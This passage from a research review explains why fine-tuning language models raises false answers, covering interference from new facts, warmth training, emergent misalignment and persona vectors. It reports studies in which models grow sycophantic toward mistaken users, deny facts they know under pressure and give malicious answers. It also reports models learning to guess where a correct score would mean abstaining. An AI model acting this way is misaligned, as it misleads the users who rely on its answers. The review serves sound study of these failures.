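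Larger models were no better at keeping their correct answers. On the attribute taught with unknown people, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%, compared with 50% for Llama 3.2-1B, although the two larger models trained for only one epoch and at a lower learning rate. When Qwen 2.5-1.5B was trained on real facts from EntityQuestions instead of invented ones, it lost 37% of its correct answers on the affected relation, 3% on the other trained relations and 7% on the general set. The pattern was the same as with invented people, but the loss on the affected relation was smaller than the 54% lost on the affected attribute there.

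### From these experiments to ordinary fine-tuning

Few developers train for 50 epochs, but ordinary fine-tuning may still last long enough to do harm. Epochs are a poor unit for comparing experiments because the number of weight updates in each one varies. Gekhman and colleagues updated the weights once for every 128 examples, or about 48 times per epoch, for a total of 2,400 updates over the whole run. Kaplan and colleagues had more data and updated once for every 16 examples, at a higher learning rate. They made 1,000 updates per epoch and passed 2,400 during the third.

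Dang and colleagues found direct evidence that the number of updates matters. They ran a version of their experiment as continued pre-training, in which the model reads the questions and answers as running text. With 16 text sequences per update, accuracy on birth years was 65.5% after training on known people and 56.0% after training on unknown ones. With one sequence per update, which meant many more updates, accuracy fell to 41.9% and 1.9% respectively.

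The mix of facts matters at least as much as the length of training. About a third of the facts in Gekhman and colleagues' natural mix were Unknown, and 50 epochs of training on it lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points overall and 2.5 points on the best-known facts. A general instruction dataset is probably closer to this mix than to one with only Unknown facts, because a capable model already knows most of what it contains. A company that trains a support chatbot on this year's product names is closer to Dang and colleagues' worst case, because every product fact in the training data is new. The company could protect the model's other knowledge about products by including older product facts that the model already knows.

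Most of these results concern short answers to one kind of question. Gekhman and colleagues did not test long answers or mix in other tasks, and they trained all of the model's weights, not an adapter. Some evidence comes from more ordinary settings. Kaplan and colleagues saw a smaller fall, 7.4 points from the peak, when they trained on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Gekhman and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Sheng-Chieh Lin's team, in which training on answers from a model that could look things up made a model less factual than training on answers from one that could not. The likely reason is that the retrieved text contained facts new to the model being trained. To reduce this risk, Meta aligned the instruction data for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pre-training.

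### Do specialised medical models show the effect?

Developers make medical models by training general models further on medical material. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.012), but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, is far more capable than the MedGemma models and did not start from the same weights. Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge.

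Comparing models of the same size helps a little. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, asked ten models 1,000 questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med 7B got 7.5% right, against 40.3% for the general LLaVA-1.5 7B, and MedGemma 4B got 27.0%, against 64.2% for the general Qwen3-VL 4B. However, much of the gap comes from questions containing a false assumption, on which MedGemma scored 2.4% and Qwen3-VL 74.8%. On ordinary questions about an image, MedGemma trailed by about 14 points (51.2% against 64.8%). A model may go along with a false assumption without having forgotten any medicine. *MedVH*, another test with medical images, found that medical models hallucinated more than general ones even though they did better on standard medical tasks.

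The fairest comparison is between a medical model and the general model it came from, and the medical model does better on medical knowledge. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma 4B scored 64.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the general model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 52.4%. MedGemma scored higher on 11 of the 12 text tests and lower on college biology, where it scored 70.8% and Gemma scored 77.8%. These tests measure accuracy in and around medicine, so they don't show whether MedGemma now gives more false answers about history or geography.

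## Why does learning new facts damage old ones?

Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether it knows or not, because every training question comes with a definite answer, including questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The second is that the weights can hold only so much information, so a model with little room left has to overwrite old facts to record new ones. The third is interference between similar subjects. A model represents these in similar ways, so a weight change that records a fact about one town also affects what the model recalls about towns like it.

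Kaplan and colleagues derived a different prediction from each explanation. If the cause is a habit of answering, the damage should be the same whatever the new facts are about, provided the model didn't know them. If the model lacks capacity, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. If the cause is interference, the damage should mostly affect old facts whose subjects resemble those of the new facts. More than one explanation could apply to the same model.

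### A test with invented places

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which countries a set of made-up places were in. They made some of the names by recombining tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads, from real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other places got random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each place a real country at random and always asked "Which country is X located in?", so only the names differed. They then tested the model on facts it already knew that were held out of the training.

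The model learned every new fact in every run and still answered at least 90% of the known questions in its training data. Its accuracy on the held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries used as answers with invented country names or random labels, the drops were similar, at 38–41 points with a million name-like places and about 4 with a million identifiers.

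They also tried intermediate names, made by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. A representation is a long list of numbers, and they compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As a check, they trained a simple classifier to recognise cities from their representations, and it gave real cities an average probability of 0.91 of being cities. The losses below are for 10,000 new places of each kind.

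| New places | Similarity to real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a new name resembled a real city, the more old facts the model lost. This resemblance existed before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created it.

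### What the test rules out

A million short facts should fill only a small fraction of this model's capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. An earlier estimate, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), is about 2 bits. A model with 1.5 billion weights could therefore hold 3 to 5.4 billion bits. If each fact links a random identifier of eight hexadecimal digits (32 bits) to one of 200 countries (about 8 bits), a million facts need roughly 40 million bits, or about 1% of that capacity.

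Pre-training has already used some of that room, and in small models with very long training it can run out. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 6 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight. In the paper's experiments, models close to saturation could not absorb new information without forgetting, and among models with equal pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less. Qwen evidently had room for a million identifiers without losing many of its best-known facts, though it may have lost less well-known ones, which this test did not cover.

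The result is also evidence against the idea that training teaches the model a habit of answering every question. Both kinds of place were new to the model and came with definite answers, yet only one kind did much harm. The model could still learn a narrower habit that depends on what the name looks like. Training on name-like places might teach it to guess a country for anything that sounds like a town, while training on identifiers might teach it to guess only for strings that begin with "Loc_". The name-like places may also have taught the model to ignore useful clues. An ending such as "-grad" can help identify a real town's country, but it is no help in training data that assigns countries to such names at random.

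Invented places also differ from most of what a model learns in fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues say they avoided invented facts partly because new facts usually concern subjects already in the model's training data. A politician may appear in that data many times without the model learning where she was born. Because the model already represents her name, learning her birthplace could disturb other facts about her in a way that learning about Bergadena could not.

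### Changes in the model's representations

If interference causes the damage, the model's representations of real places should change as it learns similar invented places. Kaplan and colleagues looked for this change in the runs with 10,000 new places. They took the representation of each held-out name at its last token in a middle layer, and calculated drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the representation before training and the one after.

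Drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch for both kinds of new place, presumably because the model was learning the question format. It stayed there for random identifiers but rose to about 11% for name-like places. With self-distillation, which limits changes to the model's outputs and largely prevents the loss of old facts, drift stopped near 5% for name-like places too. Only the run that reached 11% seriously damaged old facts.

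The representations of real places also moved relative to one another. The similarity between pairs changed by about 0.07 on average in ordinary training on name-like places, compared with 0.02 under self-distillation. If all the representations had moved together, these similarities would have stayed the same. Real and invented places became less similar, by about 0.09, as if the model were learning to tell them apart. These measurements fit interference well, but they don't show that drift causes forgetting, only that the two occur together.

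### How one new fact can overturn an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, called an associative memory. Each subject x has a key, k(x), which is its internal representation, and each possible answer y has a vector, u(y). The memory is a table of weights, W, made by multiplying each subject's answer vector by its key and adding up the results:

W = sum over stored subjects x of u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ

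To answer a question about a subject, the memory gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

Substituting the first formula into the second shows that every stored fact contributes to the score, in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key of the subject in question. This overlap is the dot product of the two keys, which equals their cosine similarity when both have length 1. Milan's scores would depend only on the entry for Milan if all keys were at right angles to each other, but real keys overlap, so other places contribute a little too.

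Suppose the model now learns a new fact, with subject n and answer a. Training lowers the loss −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability that the model gives the right answer. The slope of this loss is p(a) − 1 for the right answer's score and p(y) for any other answer's. One training step with learning rate η therefore changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u(a) − ū) k(n)ᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. This adds an entry of the same form as those already in the memory. For a stored subject h, the score of answer y changes by

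η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(n) · k(h)]

The first bracket is the effect on the answer, which is the same for every stored subject. The second is the overlap between the new key and the old one, which determines how much of that effect applies to the old subject.

Suppose a memory contains only "Milan is in Italy" and allows two answers, Italy and Greece. All vectors have length 1, the two answer vectors are at right angles, and Bergadena's key overlaps Milan's by 0.8. Bergadena then starts with a score of 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, so the model assigns a 69% probability to Italy.

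A training step with η = 1 teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece by raising Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.69 and lowering its score for Italy by the same amount. Milan's overlap with Bergadena is 0.8, so its scores shift in the same directions by about 0.55, which is enough to put Greece ahead of Italy. If the new place is instead Loc_fcfb46ee, whose overlap with Milan is only 0.1, Milan's scores change by about 0.05.

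| Milan's scores | Italy | Greece | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 0.00 | Italy |
| After learning "Bergadena is in Greece" | 0.45 | 0.55 | Greece |
| After learning "Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece" | 0.95 | 0.05 | Italy |

In practice the learning rate is tiny, and a well-known fact gives way only after many such pushes. Pushes towards different countries partly cancel, but their random fluctuations add up. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the result as

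chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η √(S/d)))

Here g is a decreasing function, m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning, d is the number of values in a key, and S is the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old one. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate. A large lead makes a fact less likely to be forgotten, which may be why less firmly learned facts were damaged more in the same researchers' main experiment.

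If new answers have become more likely than old ones, the model's wrong answers should often come from the new facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested a model that learned new facts over twenty successive rounds of training on repeated statements. Among wrong answers about facts the model could no longer recall, 225 of 327 (69%) contained material from a fact it learned later. The figure was 1% when the training used varied examples, but the model forgot only three facts that thoroughly.

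### Where the account is too simple

The derivation treats the model's knowledge as a single table, although real models spread it over many layers. Kaplan and colleagues show that the result has a similar form when several tables contribute. The derivation also keeps the keys fixed during training, although the measured representations drifted by up to 11%. It treats the answer vectors as random directions and adds up the training steps as if each had no effect on the next.

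The mathematics also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of those answers is the answer to the old fact. Both assumptions are plainly false for the experiments. With a million places and a few hundred countries at most, thousands of new places must share a country, and many of them are in Italy. The last step, which converts the size of the fluctuations into a chance of forgetting, also assumes that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

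Even some of those predictions fail if the similarities in the first table are used as the overlaps. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers would give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places could give at most 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. One likely reason is that all the representations in a model have something in common, which raises every similarity without making two particular places easy to confuse.

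### A push that affects many facts at once

Overlap between representations can itself damage old facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model from scratch on biographies of two groups of invented people. The groups' answers came from separate sets, so no one in group A shared a home city with anyone in group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's set.

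The model's recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. Recall partly recovered as the model learned about them, even though group A never appeared in the fine-tuning data. It then slowly declined again.

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to the similarity of the hometown questions. The similarity gives the keys a shared component, so early training pushes all of them towards group B's cities. The push hides the facts about group A but preserves most of the differences between them. The model also rescales its representations to a fixed size, so a large shared push shrinks the part that identifies each person. This shrinking becomes a handicap once the model has learned the new people individually, and further training reverses the push. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the final decline. When Palit and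 colleagues subtracted the average change from the scores for group A, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ordinary text. The model recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, but not when they were about the manufacturers of real products. The researchers suggest that the shared push remained useful for the product facts because the kind of product is a clue to its maker (cars are made by carmakers, for example). The two datasets differ in other ways, so this explanation is less certain than the one for the small model.

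This adds a second form of interference to Kaplan and colleagues' account. Their name-like places probably caused mostly the slower, fact-specific damage. The study spread the new answers evenly over real countries, so pushes in a shared direction would largely cancel. The real places' representations also moved relative to one another instead of shifting together.

### A habit of guessing

The best evidence for the behavioural explanation is that Gekhman and colleagues found damage even on kinds of question that were not in the training data. They conclude that the model was probably learning to produce answers without a basis in its knowledge. But a push shared across similar questions could have the same effect, because all the questions had the same short format. The losses were also less than half as large on these other kinds of question as on the kinds in the training data. A general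 habit explains that difference less well than damage that weakens as questions become less alike.

The evidence of a habit is stronger for questions the model could not answer in the first place. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reason that a model can't easily connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, but can still lower its training loss by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions in general. They call this a "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever it is asked another unfamiliar question.

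They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, this was true only of familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

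Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with questions from TriviaQA. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on familiarity. The second model had therefore learned to abstain according to how familiar a question was, rather than just to abstain more often.

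Training by reward can teach a model either to guess or to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but learned to abstain when there was no penalty for it.

This habit makes the model guess where it would once have abstained, whereas interference makes it give false answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Kaplan and colleagues' test with invented places counted only losses among facts the model had known well, so it gives little evidence of how often the model guessed on other questions. The two explanations can therefore account for different parts of the same rise in false answers. They may also overlap on facts the model barely knows, if it treats a question it could have answered as unfamiliar and guesses.

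### Less attention to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The shares of attention add up to 1, so less attention to the name in a question means more to the other words. They measured how much attention Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave the person's name as it began its answer, averaging over the middle and later layers, where attention to names was highest.

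Attention to names fell along with accuracy, both when the share of unknown facts rose and when Dang and colleagues removed the remaining known facts of the same kind. Training on known facts increased attention to names. A model that hardly uses the name in "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" can do little more than answer with a common major.

To test whether attention was a cause, they added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers during training. With the penalty, the model lost far less accuracy on the kind of fact it was learning and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it. The penalty must therefore have helped on those questions in some other way, perhaps by preserving the information attention passes on rather than which words it focuses on. When the model trained only on known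 facts, the penalty reduced accuracy by 3.7%.

Dang and colleagues also examined how the damage spreads between tasks. They trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, then tested it on variants whose wording was similar or different and whose meaning was the same or different. For example, if the original question asked whether someone's birth year was odd, a variant with similar wording but a different meaning asked whether it was even.

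| Test questions | Tokens shared with the training task | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Wording mattered much more than meaning. This broadly agrees with the interference account if a key represents the whole question, not just its subject. But similar wording alone can't explain the damage, because Kaplan and colleagues used identical wording for name-like places and random identifiers, and the identifiers did little harm. In Dang and colleagues' data, the unknown people had the same sort of names as the known ones, so the new questions resembled the old ones in both name and wording.

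It is also unclear whether the loss of attention comes first. When Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, the model forgot about as much as when they trained everything, with accuracy on held-out known facts ending at 78.2% and 78.0% respectively. The damage therefore does not require changes to the attention weights. Attention could still have shifted, because it depends on representations that the feed-forward layers alter. In that case, lower attention to names would result from disturbed representations, though it might then cause further errors.

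## Can fine-tuning raise factual error when it teaches no new facts?

Fine-tuning can raise the rate of false answers even when the training data contains few facts that are new to the model. Developers often fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, such as its tone or how it reasons through problems, and expect its knowledge to stay the same. If false answers then become more common, interference from new facts is an unlikely cause. The model may have lost facts in some other way, or it may retain them but answer differently.

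### Training a model to sound warmer

The best-controlled evidence comes from training models to be friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They trained the models on 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be more empathetic and informal while keeping the same meaning and facts. They compared each original model with its warm version after two epochs of training, when its warmth had nearly levelled off.

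Each model answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded. Ibrahim and colleagues did not count refusals, except on the disinformation questions, where they counted them as correct.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average of these four increases is 6.8 points. A regression that accounts for differences between tests and models gives 7.43 points, partly because it weights the small disinformation test less.

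The paper's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points, because it includes questions with added remarks from the user. Some remarks stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France), and others said that the user was sad. The table shows the rise in error rate for each model, in points averaged over the four tests, as reported in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

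| Model | Question alone | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

When the prompt contained only the question, Mistral Small was the only model whose error rate rose by more than 10 points. Across all 18 wordings, the rise exceeded 10 points in a little over a third of the 90 combinations of model and wording. The abstract's range therefore describes the bad cases, and 7.43 points is a better estimate of the rise for a plain factual question.

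In the regression, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness but shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

### Four checks on the warmth result

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether the training had damaged the models in other ways. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But Llama 8B also had the smallest rise in errors on plain questions, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to have caused the errors.

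The second check was whether shorter replies explained the increase in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and the grader accepted a reply if any part of it contained the right answer, so shorter replies had fewer chances to be right. However, an extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower. After adjusting for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

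In the third and most informative check, the researchers had the same replies rewritten in a "cold" style, direct and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on those. Error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Any facts in the conversations were in both sets of training data, so they can't explain why only the warm models got worse. The two styles may differ in more than warmth, though, and GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold version.

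Finally, they instructed three of the original models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them. The effect was weaker and less consistent. In the preprint's results for plain questions, the instruction raised Qwen 32B's error rate by 4.1 points but lowered Llama 70B's by 4.4. When the user also stated a false belief, Qwen's error rate rose by 9.3 points. An instruction can't erase anything from the weights, so Qwen evidently gave false answers to questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

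### Do warm models know less or guess more?

More guessing can't explain most of the rise in errors. By the preprint's count across all tests and wordings, Mistral Small refused 177 times before warmth training and 559 times after, yet it had the largest rise in errors on plain questions. Qwen 32B refused about equally often, 306 times before and 304 after. The two Llama models refused less often after training, mainly on medical questions (Llama 8B's medical refusals fell from 708 to 56), so guessing may explain part of their rise.

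Some of the false answers plainly do not come from missing knowledge. When asked for the deadliest war the United States did not take part in, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

The rise on TriviaQA is harder to explain. Training a model to please users could lead it to agree with a sad or mistaken user's false claim, but a bare question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party contains no claim to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations used to train models, so training for one may weaken the other. That could make a model less factually accurate in general. Fine-tuning may also have made some of the trivia harder to recall. MMLU scores might not show this, because picking the right option is easier than producing a name.

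### Training on bad answers in one subject

In 2025, Jan Betley's team reported that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on bad conduct in one narrow area leads to bad conduct elsewhere. Researchers mostly test for malicious answers, such as advice to rob a bank, rather than factual errors.

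In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, most of which contain wrong answers on one subject, such as car repair, law or personal finance. To measure hallucination, they asked the models 400 questions from TruthfulQA and HaluEval and had two other models compare the free-form answers with a reference. They excluded refusals, incoherent replies and any question on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

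The table gives each model's hallucination rate before fine-tuning, the average rise afterwards, and the average change on three tests of general ability (science questions, mathematics and following instructions).

| Model | Hallucination rate before | Rise after fine-tuning | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 30.5% | 50.5 points | −6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 33.4 points | −1.7 points |
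| Qwen3 8B | 34.8% | 20.1 points | +1.0 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.7% | 18.7 points | +0.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.7% | 15.3 points | −5.9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.8% | 14.0 points | +1.3 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 23.5% | 0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 0.1 points | +0.3 points |

These rises are much larger than those from warmth training, but they vary greatly, and the two newest models hardly changed. The training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because the researchers trained adapters, which reached the attention weights in only 16 of that model's 64 layers.

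The bad answers themselves seem to be the cause, and not the subject or the format. For all but the insecure-code dataset, Domingues and colleagues also trained on good answers to the same questions. To compare models that start from different rates, they divide each rise by the room left for it:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average hallucination shift was 0.25 after training on bad answers and 0.03 after training on good ones. A model whose hallucination rate rises from 20% to 40% has a shift of 0.25. The shift after training on bad answers was nearly as large on HaluEval's ordinary knowledge questions as on TruthfulQA, so the models did not just become more likely to repeat superstitions. But each result comes from a single training run, and the models may have seen some of the test questions in pre-training.

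### Lost facts or avoidable falsehoods?

Most of these false answers look avoidable. Llama 3.3 70B's hallucination rate rose by 33 points while its general ability fell by less than 2, and Qwen3 8B's rose by 20 points while its ability slightly improved. Across all the runs, the correlation between the change in hallucination rate and the change in ability was only −0.27. Ministral, however, lost nearly 7 points of general ability, which may explain some of its extra errors. The ability tests also include few questions about obscure facts, so a model could forget many dates and names without scoring lower.

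Domingues and colleagues provide better evidence, using prompts from a test called MASK that state a fact and then pressure the model to deny it. After training on bad answers, the models denied such facts more often, with an average shift of 0.40. Forgetting can't be the reason, since the fact is in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B became 12 points more deceptive on MASK with almost no change in its hallucination rate, so a willingness to deny facts under pressure is evidently different from a tendency to get ordinary questions wrong.

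A steering experiment also suggests that the knowledge survives. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activations (the values it computes while reading and writing text) to change its behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an "honesty" direction taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4%. A single direction couldn't restore thousands of lost facts, so the model probably still had them. But MASK tests honesty under pressure, and nobody has shown that the same steering repairs answers to plain trivia.

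Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made a GPT-4o model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed the misalignment with further training on about 200 harmless examples. A dataset that small could hardly have retaught the model much. But their measure of misalignment counts malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so a model could pass it and still get facts wrong.

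Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to represent different characters from text by and about all sorts of people, and that training on bad car advice strengthens an unpleasant one. They found an internal feature they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. A character who doesn't care about the truth would presumably give false answers on any subject, so training on bad car advice could also affect answers about history.

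Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, thinks that training on insecure code mainly weakens the effects of earlier post-training, so the model reverts towards its base version. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, the assistant built from it, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The base model and the version trained on insecure code gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a reply about wanting to kill people, while the original assistant gave it a much lower probability.

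The two explanations predict different rates of false answers to factual questions. If the model is only reverting, it should lose what post-training taught it about abstaining and avoiding common myths, but give false answers no more often than the base model. If it has taken on a character who gives bad answers, it could do much worse than the base model, even on easy questions. Domingues and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model only with the assistant it came from, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Ministral's average rise of 50 points would be surprisingly large if reversion were the only cause.

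### A hallucination direction inside the model

Runjin Chen's team developed a method for watching such changes inside a model, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, and hallucination, in the sense of making things up, is one of the traits they studied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how the method works. Starting from a description of the trait in ordinary language, an automated procedure collects activations from replies that show the trait and replies that don't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

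v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The procedure does this at several layers and keeps the one where steering works best. It steers the model by replacing each activation h with h + αv during text generation. A positive α increases fabrication, and a negative α reduces it.

The same vector can track fine-tuning. A researcher runs the same prompts through the model before and after training and measures how far the average activation has moved along v. If it has moved towards hallucination, the training has probably made the model more likely to make things up, even if the data looked harmless. The measurement can't show which facts, if any, the model has lost.

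In steering during training, which the textbook calls preventative training, the developer adds the hallucination vector while the model learns. Suppose the training examples contain invented details, and the model could fit them best by moving two units along that vector. If the developer adds those two units, the weights no longer need to change to produce them. When the developer removes the addition after training, the model returns to roughly its original tendency to hallucinate. Subtracting the vector after ordinary training is simpler, but the unwanted change stays in the weights, so the model needs steering every time it runs.

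Fine-tuning on made-up answers can make a model give false answers on subjects outside the training data. Domingues and colleagues trained all eight of their models on one of Chen's datasets, which contains about 5,000 questions with made-up answers. They then tested the models on subjects that did not appear in it. The hallucination shift was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, which means that nearly every answer that could become false did so. It was 0.48 for Gemma 3 12B and at most 0.01 for the two newest models. These figures are rough because only 23 test questions were on new subjects.

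The Llama model seems to have learned to invent answers. Its result is hard to explain as forgetting, because training on 5,000 invented answers about other subjects is unlikely to have overwritten nearly all the facts the test covered. Steering could help reduce invented answers by making the model abstain or give an answer it still has, but it can't supply a fact that the weights no longer contain.

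### Training by reward

Training by reward can also spread false answers, even though it gives the model no text to copy. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, for inaccurate replies about health, law and car maintenance, and for insecure code. In many cases, the model became misaligned on other subjects too. Rewards can only reinforce replies the model already produces, so it must have been capable of this behaviour beforehand.

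Developers don't normally reward inaccuracy. A more ordinary problem is a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, which gives abstaining no value. Suppose a model abstains on a type of question with probability q and is right with probability p when it answers. Then

expected reward = (1 − q) × p

The expected reward always rises when the model abstains less, however small the chance that its guesses are right. If the model abstains 60% of the time and its guesses are right 5% of the time, its expected reward is 0.02. If it stops abstaining, the reward rises to 0.05, but the share of questions it answers falsely rises from 38% to 95%. The model has lost no knowledge and gives slightly more correct answers. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also reward guessing, but in fine-tuning the reward directly changes the model's weights. A penalty for wrong answers can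 reverse the effect, as it did in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

Li and Ng compared models with and without extensive training in long reasoning. The table shows the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and on HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, and how often each model picked the right one of two answers on HaluEval.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
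| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 59.1% → 51.1% | 70.6% → 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 32.0% → 3.1% | 38.4% → 11.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 12.2% → 4.6% | 36.7% → 14.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 53.1% → 56.0% | 62.6% → 70.2% |

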